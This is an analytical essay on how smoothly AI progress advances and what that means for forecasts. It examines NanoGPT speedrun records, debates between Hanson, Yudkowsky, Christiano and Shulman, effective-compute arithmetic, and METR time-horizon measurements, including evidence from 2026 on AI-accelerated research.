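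One large invention can produce a smooth curve if computation grows steadily, so a smooth curve does not prove that progress consists of many small advances. Grace described progress in older fields as incremental, but *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that her estimates required a good deal of judgement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only if developers have enough computation to use them. A sudden large improvement in algorithms would then have a limited effect at first, and the rest of the gain would come as developers acquired more chips.

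This pattern also makes large advances hard to recognise early. An innovation that will eventually cut the computation needed a hundredfold may save little in a small experiment, and some could even look harmful. Whether an advance counts as large can depend on how much computation researchers had when they tested it.

### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, all contestants use eight H100 chips and each record builds on the code of the previous one, which makes the sizes of successive advances comparable. The table gives the speedup from each of the first 22 improvements. The times come from Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's list, and the last column gives each improvement's share of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

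| Record | Date | Minutes | Speedup | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | – | – |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | 1.43 | 13% |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | 1.26 | 8% |
| 4 | 11 October 2024 | 22.3 | 1.12 | 4% |
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | 1.47 | 14% |
| 6 | 18 October 2024 | 13.1 | 1.16 | 5% |
| 7 | 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | 1.09 | 3% |
| 8 | 3 November 2024 | 10.8 | 1.11 | 4% |
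| 9 | 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | 1.32 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 November 2024 | 7.8 | 1.05 | 2% |
| 11 | 10 November 2024 | 7.2 | 1.08 | 3% |
| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 1.43 | 13% |
| 13 | 24 November 2024 | 4.66 | 1.08 | 3% |
| 14 | 4 December 2024 | 4.41 | 1.06 | 2% |
| 15 | 8 December 2024 | 3.95 | 1.12 | 4% |
| 16 | 10 December 2024 | 3.80 | 1.04 | 1% |
| 17 | 17 December 2024 | 3.57 | 1.06 | 2% |
| 18 | 4 January 2025 | 3.4 | 1.05 | 2% |
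| 19 | 13 January 2025 | 3.142 | 1.08 | 3% |
| 20 | 16 January 2025 | 2.992 | 1.05 | 2% |
| 21 | 26 January 2025 | 2.933 | 1.02 | 1% |
| 22 | 24 May 2025 | 2.990 | 1.01 | 0.3% |
| 23 | 25 May 2025 | 2.979 | 1.00 | 0.1% |

Record 22 looks slower than record 21 because the organisers had changed the timing rules. Its speedup is calculated relative to a new timing of record 21, which took 3.014 minutes under the later conditions.

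The four largest improvements account for half of the gain, and the effective number is 12 out of 22. These figures probably exaggerate how much single advances differ, because three of those four records combine several changes. Record 5, for example, combines four. If every change within a record contributed equally, the effective number would rise to about 18.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, followed the contest until March 2026. By then 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average improvement fell from 22% for records 2 to 12 to 5% for records 13 to 23 and 1.4% for records 24 to 77. The four largest improvements in the table account for about 40% of the 31-fold speedup, again on a logarithmic scale.

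Other accounts of the later period also describe small steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a forum post, lists 16 changes from mid-2025 that each saved roughly half a second to four seconds. The effective number of changes is 11, so no single change dominated. *Aster* (2026) reports that the AI system Aster cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, a gain of 1.6%, and that two earlier AI systems had achieved gains of 0.9% and 1.3%.

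If the last 54 improvements were all the same size, the effective number of improvements for the whole contest would be about 19 in just under two years. With 19 equal advances arriving at random on a trend that doubles every two years, the two-year factor would typically fall between 1.7 and 2.3. By this measure, the speedrun's improvements are too numerous and too similar in size to explain the full range from 1.5 to 3.

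#### Uneven effort

The records came in clusters, however. Nobody set one between June and October 2024, or between late January and late May 2025. If records arrived at random at the contest's average pace, the chance of none in a given four-month period would be about one in a million. Between early October 2024 and mid-January 2025, the record time fell more than tenfold, about two thirds of the total gain. The number of people working on the task probably explains more of this fluctuation than the size of single advances does.

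A second track of the contest, which uses a larger model, shows how much effort matters. The first record was 5.8 hours, and almost eight months later the second cut this to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold improvement. The contestant had simply scaled up methods that others had developed on the smaller model. The next six records reduced the time only to 24.5 minutes, so the first improvement accounts for 93% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

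Anyone who saw only that track would conclude that progress is extremely lumpy, even though the big jump consists of many small advances made elsewhere. The same thing can happen whenever someone applies the latest methods to a task that has been neglected for a while.

#### What the large steps consisted of

An improvement can also be large without being original. METR classified every record by the depth of its main idea and by where the idea came from. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a 21-fold speedup, while deep ideas and breakthroughs gave about 1.5-fold. Methods that contestants imported directly gave 6.7-fold, methods they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and their own inventions gave 1.6-fold. Record 12, for example, came mainly from adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software library whose developers had done the difficult work outside the contest.

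The most influential invention, Muon, produced a fairly modest speedup. This new rule for adjusting a model's parameters, introduced in record 3, improved the time by a factor of 1.26. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR warns that other tricks may work only on small models, and Trendshift's copy of the record list provides some support. The contestants' methods of October 2024 made training more than three times faster on the small model. When they scaled those methods up to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training cost 2.5 times less than the baseline.

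*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that training time in the contest fell almost in proportion to the number of calculations, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from better algorithms and little from using the chips better. Since 2019, though, the computation needed to reach GPT-2's performance has fallen by only about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, according to two analyses cited by METR. The contest's much faster pace therefore comes partly from catching up with methods researchers had already developed.

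### The dispute over large jumps

Several researchers have debated whether AI progress will continue to consist mainly of moderate advances. The economist Robin Hanson asks whether one team could make a discovery large enough to leave all the others far behind. He argues that most of the value of innovation generally comes from many small improvements, and that computer science looks no different so far. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons.

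Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against the view that progress comes from many small advances. The program discarded human knowledge of Go and then surpassed earlier programs. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should change our estimate of how often such events occur very little, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

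Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning depends unusually heavily on a few large advances. In most disciplines, the distribution of citations among papers has nearly the same shape once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. The shape is roughly lognormal, with many papers receiving few citations and a few receiving a great many. If advances in machine learning varied unusually widely in importance, Hanson would expect citations to its papers to vary unusually widely too. He predicted that they would not, but presented no separate analysis of machine learning.

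Even if Hanson's prediction is right, citations may be a poor measure of how much an advance improves performance. He considers the possibility that citations depend only on a paper's rank within its field, in which case very different distributions of importance would produce similar citation counts, but he thinks this is unlikely. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to doubt the measure. In them, some popular methods, including RMSNorm, barely reduced the computation needed. Researchers value these methods partly because they make training more reliable.

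A shared distribution would also not show how steady progress is. If the sizes of advances are lognormal and their logarithms have a standard deviation of s, the effective number of advances is the actual number divided by e^(s²), on average over many advances. For 100 advances, the effective number is 37 if s is 1 but only about two if s is 2. Two fields with the same distribution can also produce different numbers of advances each year. The citation test compares machine learning with other fields, which is useful for Hanson's question about a runaway leader, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how much growth will fluctuate.

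Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, makes an argument closer to the averaging calculation. He thinks the law of large numbers works well as a first approximation because thousands or millions of people contribute. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of a 2021 discussion, he describes measured software progress as similar in speed to hardware progress and "not drastically jumpy", meaning that ten years of gains do not arrive in one year. He expects progress to be even smoother on measures that matter to large markets.

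Having many researchers does not guarantee steady progress, because they can spend their time refining the same few ideas. The law of large numbers smooths progress only if the effective number of advances is large, and thousands of researchers do not necessarily produce thousands of independent advances of similar size. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the effective number was only about two for 11 years of work by a large research community.

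Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects progress on valuable problems to be gradual because many people compete to solve them. He would be surprised by a giant jump on a problem where many people are already making steady progress. He presents this as a tendency with exceptions, and expects jumps more often in neglected areas. He thinks that by the time AI can transform the economy, the relevant research will be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021.

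The speedrun's shrinking improvements fit this view, as does the 12-fold jump on its neglected second track. But the improvements may also have shrunk because contestants used up the easy ideas, which would have happened even with less competition.

Yudkowsky thinks that past averages place little limit on the next discovery. He argues that whether a much better algorithm exists, and how much better it is, are facts about the physical world that statistics about bridges and ships cannot settle. He compares advanced AI to the first aeroplane: "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He doubts that people at the time could have predicted the flight from a long trend in transport, although someone looking back could fit it into one.

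He still expects the trend on a benchmark that researchers already track to continue for at least the next step, partly because they optimise for it. The dispute therefore gives little guidance on how much training costs will fall in the next two years. It is mainly about whether a rare discovery could create abilities that no current measure captures well.

Shulman said that a sudden large improvement in automated programming or in solving problems from the Putnam mathematics competition would count in Yudkowsky's favour, if it came from a discovery much bigger than the transformer and not from more computation. Yudkowsky agreed that such jumps are more likely on his view, but did not predict one within three years. He also doubted that a discovery would need to be much bigger than the transformer to cause a sharp improvement. The size of the transformer's own effect bears on this question,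 and estimates of it depend heavily on scale.

#### The argument over EfficientZero

EfficientZero, a system from 2021, became a test case for Christiano's view. It learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Its average score relative to human players was about 2.7 times the previous best for that amount of play. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

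Yudkowsky pointed out that a ratio of scores is a poor measure of the size of an advance. He wanted to know how many frames the previous best method would have needed to match EfficientZero. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that a version of MuZero, the DeepMind system on which EfficientZero builds, would have needed about four times as many. Christiano found that plausible. He guessed that methods had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold one year earlier, which would make the yearly gains 4, 2 and 4, and he did not find such a sequence surprising.

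These figures are guesses, but they suggest an ordinary fluctuation in a fast-moving field. The average gain is 3.2-fold a year, so a fourfold gain equals 1.2 years of average progress and a twofold gain equals 0.6 years. With the same relative variation, a technology that normally doubles every two years would improve by 52%, 23% and 52% in successive years instead of 41% every year. Each pair of consecutive years also gives a total gain of eightfold. At the average rate of the two earlier years, EfficientZero made about 1.3 years of progress in one year. Ten years of progress at that rate would have been a gain of more than 30,000-fold.

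Christiano also gave reasons to expect a jump on this benchmark. Few people had worked on learning Atari games from so little play, and MuZero's developers had not aimed for it. An academic group had published the previous best method in 2020. EfficientZero combined a similar way of predicting the game to that method's with MuZero's search through possible moves, and Christiano thought this combination alone would have brought a large gain.

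Yudkowsky objected that if neglect can explain a large jump, then advanced AI could also come from a neglected area, and a jump there would be no more surprising. He added that if jumps on unprofitable benchmarks do not count against Christiano's view, then smooth progress on them should not count in its favour. Christiano agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from a crowded field. He was willing to bet that it would, because he expected any approach close to success to attract enormous investment.

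The exchange therefore depends on a prediction about where the most important research will happen. EfficientZero does not test that prediction, because both sides accept that a small field can make a fourfold advance in a year. However, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested that DeepMind's lack of effort on this benchmark would count against Christiano if DeepMind regarded efficient learning in games as an important step towards general AI. Christiano replied that the benchmark was not very interesting.

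### Very large jumps in other technologies

Shulman said that data collected by AI Impacts had made him more confident that large jumps are rare. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, reports that jumps equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished investigating. Calculating a rate would also require the number of technologies and years examined.

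Whether the transformer is an ordinary advance or one of the rare jumps AI Impacts was looking for also depends on what counts as earlier progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 levels of computation. At the average improvement of 2.8-fold a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that gain would take about four years. But that average includes the transformer. Without it, the researchers' reconstruction leaves a 9.5-fold gain over 11 years, and at that rate a 77-fold gain would take about 21 years.

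AI Impacts leaves out cases in which a quantity goes from zero to something, since such a jump can be unimportant. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, infinitely increases the number of such scooters. Yudkowsky's example of the Wright Flyer is also such a case, so the survey cannot show that he is wrong. AI Impacts answers that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already tracking. Ajeya Cotra made a similar point in the discussions with Yudkowsky. The first flight suddenly raised the height that powered machines could reach, but it did not suddenly change the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce.

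This reply works well for inventions that start out weak and expensive, but it is less reassuring if the first working version is already powerful, as with the atomic bomb. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that many small improvements to the bomb each added nothing to its yield until together they produced an explosion equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT.

The survey's ten-year jumps, each 32-fold on a doubling trend, have little bearing on fluctuations of 1.5-fold to threefold. If yearly changes were normally distributed with a volatility of 0.3, such a jump would be more than 11 standard deviations from the average and would essentially never happen. Since such jumps do happen, they must have different causes from ordinary fluctuations, or large changes must be much more common than a normal distribution implies. The speedrun and the experiments on single innovations are more informative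 about ordinary fluctuations, although each covers only part of AI research.

Steady progress in the past is weak evidence against rare jumps. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of a 32-fold jump, and its average logarithmic growth rate, including jumps, corresponds to a doubling every two years. The jumps would contribute only a tenth of its growth, but they would add more variance than ordinary fluctuations with a volatility of 0.3. A 20-year record would have an 82% chance of containing no jumps.

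## How much the fluctuations matter for a forecast

Forecasters usually want a date, such as the year when a developer could afford to train a certain kind of AI system. A threefold fluctuation in hardware or algorithms changes that date less when the other inputs grow quickly, because their growth soon makes up for a shortfall.

### Adding hardware, spending and algorithms

Effective compute, C, is the product of price-performance H, spending on training S and algorithmic efficiency A. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

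- ln C = ln H + ln S + ln A

The yearly changes in these logarithms therefore add up too. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, and recommends summarizing this as four- to fivefold. If training computation grows fivefold a year and price-performance doubles every two years, spending must grow about 3.5-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

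| Component | Yearly factor | Yearly change in the logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.4 | 0.35 | 13% |
| Spending | 3.5 | 1.26 | 47% |
| Algorithms | 3 | 1.10 | 41% |
| Effective compute | 15 | 2.71 | 100% |

If the three components fluctuate independently, their variances add:

- variance of the yearly change in ln C = σ_H² + σ_S² + σ_A²

If hardware, spending and algorithms each have a volatility of 0.3, which is reasonable for hardware but only a guess for the other two, the volatility of effective compute is 0.3 × √3 = 0.52. That is 1.7 times the volatility of hardware alone, but effective compute grows almost eight times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Volatility therefore falls from 87% of a year's growth for hardware to 19% for effective compute.

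Components that rise and fall together fluctuate more in total than independent ones, because each pair adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance of the total, where ρ is the correlation between the two and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.

A chip shortage can make computation per dollar fall while spending rises. If chips become 40% more expensive, a fixed budget buys 29% less computation, but a developer that raises its budget by 40% can still buy the same amount. When factories cannot make more chips, extra spending by developers as a group mainly raises the price, and the total computation they buy stays about the same. A forecaster who treats spending and computation per dollar as independent will then overestimate how much computation fluctuates.

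Hardware and algorithms are more likely to move together, because researchers need computation to test new methods. *Straight lines on graphs*, by METR researcher Joel Becker, describes a model he built with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin in which all algorithmic progress ultimately depends on computation. Becker thinks this assumption may be too strong. In a simple version of the model, a shock to the logarithm of computation changes the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency by 0.68 times as much, which is the ratio of their usual growth rates.

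| Assumption | Volatility of effective compute | Typical deviation after one year |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 0.52 | 1.7-fold |
| Spending fully offsets changes in chip prices | 0.42 | 1.5-fold |
| Shocks to computation carry over to algorithms | 0.77 | 2.2-fold |
| All three rise and fall together | 0.90 | 2.5-fold |

### How far a deviation shifts the date

If effective compute is a factor R below its trend and then grows at the usual rate g, it reaches the missing level after t years, where e^(gt) = R. The delay is therefore

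- delay in years = ln R / g

The same formula gives how early a value above the trend arrives.

| Deviation | Doubling every two years | Training computation only (5× a year) | Effective compute (15× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2 years | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2-fold | 2.0 years | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 3.2 years | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 6.6 years | 17 months | 10 months |

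A threefold shortfall causes a delay of 3.2 years if only hardware improves, but only about five months if spending also keeps growing and algorithms keep improving. Typical one-year deviations under the four correlation assumptions amount to two to four months.

GPT-4 provides a test of forecasts based on past trends. Epoch AI calculated the trends its data would have shown before the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. Training computation had been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models overall and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations at these rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The first projection is 2.6 times too low and the second 3.3 times too high, but at the actual growth rate those errors amount to only about 8 and 10 months.

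These delays are short only because spending is growing so fast, and it cannot keep up that pace for long. Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model estimates that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million. It also assumes a cap on spending for a single run, set as a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach the cap between 2027 and 2031.

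If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow only 4.2-fold a year, and a threefold shortfall would take nine months to make up. If algorithmic progress also slowed in proportion to computation, growth would fall to 1.8-fold a year and the same shortfall would take 1.9 years to make up. Fluctuations in hardware therefore matter most in forecasts that extend beyond the current boom in spending.

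### A one-time deviation and a lasting change of rate

A one-time shortfall delays every later milestone by the same amount, as long as growth returns to its old rate. If growth stays slower, the delay keeps increasing. The next table compares the two cases for a quantity that normally doubles every two years.

| Case | Growth after ten years | Years to reach 32-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold every two years | 7.6 | 17.1 |
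| 2-fold every two years | 32 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold every two years | 243 | 6.3 |
| 2-fold, after a one-time threefold shortfall | 10.7 | 13.2 |

If growth is 1.5-fold every two years instead of twofold, the gap to the trend is small at first but reaches 4.2-fold after ten years, which is larger than the one-time threefold shortfall.

Changing the growth rate from g to g′ multiplies the waiting time by g/g′. Consider a milestone that effective compute would reach in ten years at 15-fold growth a year. If price-performance grew only 1.5-fold every two years and everything else stayed the same, reaching the milestone would take 10.6 years. If price-performance tripled every two years, it would take 9.3 years. Even a lasting change in the rate of hardware progress, from one end of the hypothesised range to the other, would therefore move the date by little more than a year.

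Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters much more. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the yearly gain in training efficiency runs from 2-fold, which would put the same milestone 11.8 years away, to 50-fold, which would put it 4.9 years away. Independent yearly shocks with a total volatility of 0.52 would typically shift the date by about seven months over the ten years. The main problem for a long-range forecaster is therefore the uncertain average rate of algorithmic progress, which matters far more than fluctuations around that average.

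### Whether measured AI capability varies as much

Effective compute is an input, but forecasters ultimately care about what AI systems can do. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this measure by noting that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together many actions than with any single step.

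METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks in place of the original 170.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time since 2019 is 2.2 times as long as the doubling time since 2024. This fits the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which the doubling time itself varies by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The real change may be larger, because the period since 2019 includes the recent fast years. But changing the tasks alone shortened the recent doubling time by 19%, so some of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR used.

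Epoch AI reports a similar change. Its Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. If that rule holds throughout, the faster growth shortens the doubling time by a factor of 1.9, close to METR's 2.2. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures cover many of the same models and rely largely on tasks that a computer can score.

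#### Whether the change could be noise

METR had only six data points when it first suggested a speed-up in early 2025, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Each point is also imprecise. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its measure puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

Suppose the true doubling time is 196 days, and each model's measured horizon has an independent error that stays within a factor of two 95% of the time. By a rough calculation, with six models spread evenly over one year, the measured doubling time would usually be between 120 and 570 days, so a measurement of four months could be due to chance. With nine models over two years, the range narrows to between 153 and 274 days, so errors of this kind probably don't explain a doubling time of 89 days.

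Real shocks could explain the acceleration more easily. If they are permanent, the standard error of the average growth rate over two years is the volatility divided by √2. The difference between doubling times of 196 and 89 days would then equal two standard errors if the volatility were 1.1, or 86% of the average yearly growth in the logarithm. That volatility is very large in absolute terms, but hardware with a volatility of 0.3 and a doubling time of two years has the same ratio of volatility to growth. So if AI capability is as erratic relative to its growth as hardware, even this acceleration could be luck. Choosing 2024 as the starting point after looking at the data makes such a coincidence more likely.

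Becker also considers luck a possible explanation, since METR has only about 20 effective data points. Another cause he suspects is that developers increasingly train models on tasks with answers a computer can check, which is the same kind of task METR needs for its tests. Progress on those tasks may be real but faster than progress on work in general.

*METR Time Horizons* instead expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Developers can increase this training faster than their total computation only while it is a small part of the total. On this view, the acceleration is a few years of catch-up, and forecasts that extend it indefinitely will be too optimistic.

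#### Limits of the measurement

Part of the acceleration could come from the use of human task time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time raises a task's difficulty by the same amount. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

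METR estimates a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, over two fifths of that increase lies below 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Errors that affect all models equally do not change the slope of the time horizon trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 89 days, that would shift a forecast date by only three and a half months. The slope could change if METR used more skilled people for the harder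 tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

The time horizons of the newest models are the hardest to measure. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026, METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that correcting a mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older ones. An error that mostly affects recent models changes the slope of the trend. If only the last value fell by 20%, a doubling time of 89 days over two years would become about 92. Since May 2026, METR has also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Once leading models pass that limit, the tasks can't show whether growth has sped up, slowed or stayed the same.

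Growth curves that fit the same data equally well can give different forecasts. METR preferred an exponential to a linear or hyperbolic trend in its data up to March 2025. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth curves fit data on more recent models equally well. AI would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 if the doubling time is constant, or between mid-2028 and early 2032 if growth steadily accelerates.

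#### Evidence from late 2026

In November, METR extended its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

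METR also spent 11 weeks examining progress inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and that the true acceleration could be from 1.3-fold to threefold. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

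Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam argues that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that acceleration. Their finding and METR's can both be true if the extra money went to experiments or other uses besides training.

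The disagreement is partly about whether the change was a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with growth otherwise unchanged. He thinks data on Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. A milestone that was six years away in October 2025 would arrive after five years if Anthropic made two years of progress in one and then returned to its old pace, but after three if progress stays twice as fast.

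Records of everyday research are more mixed. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of AI agents on the company's own research tasks rises from 23% in March to 46% in October for two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 130, doubling every five months, and an 80% horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean doubling every year and a half.

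That calculation extends the curves well below the two-hour tasks, and the kinds of tasks researchers give to agents may have changed over those months. But Naam's more careful estimate for the 80% horizon at OpenAI is also 16 minutes, and he too finds that it has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied. METR, however, found very similar trends at 50% and 80% in its own tests. The rate of progress can therefore differ about as much between two measures of capability as between two periods on one measure.

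### How forecasting models represent the uncertainty

The simplest models use a fixed rate of progress, as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model does for price-performance. Such a model can still produce a range of dates by treating other quantities as uncertain, such as how much computation a transformative system would need. But that range leaves out uncertainty about the rate itself.

Epoch AI's interactive model simulates the future many times and draws new growth rates for each run. In the published specification, the basic rate of algorithmic progress comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 powers of ten a year, or 3.5-fold, and a standard deviation of 0.156. The model multiplies this rate by a second random number because the data come from image recognition, and algorithms for transformative systems may improve faster or slower. The resulting rate stays the same within each run, apart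 from a gradual slowdown as algorithms approach a limit. Progress can therefore be fast or slow throughout a simulated future, but it doesn't alternate between good and bad years.

A model with yearly shocks would include such alternation. Farmer and Lafond's random walk combines such shocks with uncertainty about the rate, but they applied it to the costs of technologies, not to the arrival of advanced AI.

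The difference between the approaches depends on how far ahead one forecasts, because the effect of an error in the rate grows in proportion to time, while the effect of independent shocks grows only with the square root of time. Epoch AI's standard deviation of 0.156 powers of ten equals 0.36 in the natural logarithm. The next table compares it with yearly shocks that have a volatility of 0.3. The comparison ignores the second random number and the limit on algorithms.

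| Years ahead | Typical deviation from uncertain rate | Typical deviation from yearly shocks | Increase in total uncertainty from adding shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 30% |
| 2 | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 16% |
| 10 | 36-fold | 2.6-fold | 3% |

The last column gives uncertainty as the standard deviation of the logarithm. Leaving out yearly shocks makes a one-year forecast of algorithmic progress noticeably overconfident, but it hardly affects a ten-year forecast that already allows for an uncertain average rate. A fixed-rate model without shocks leaves out both sources of uncertainty.
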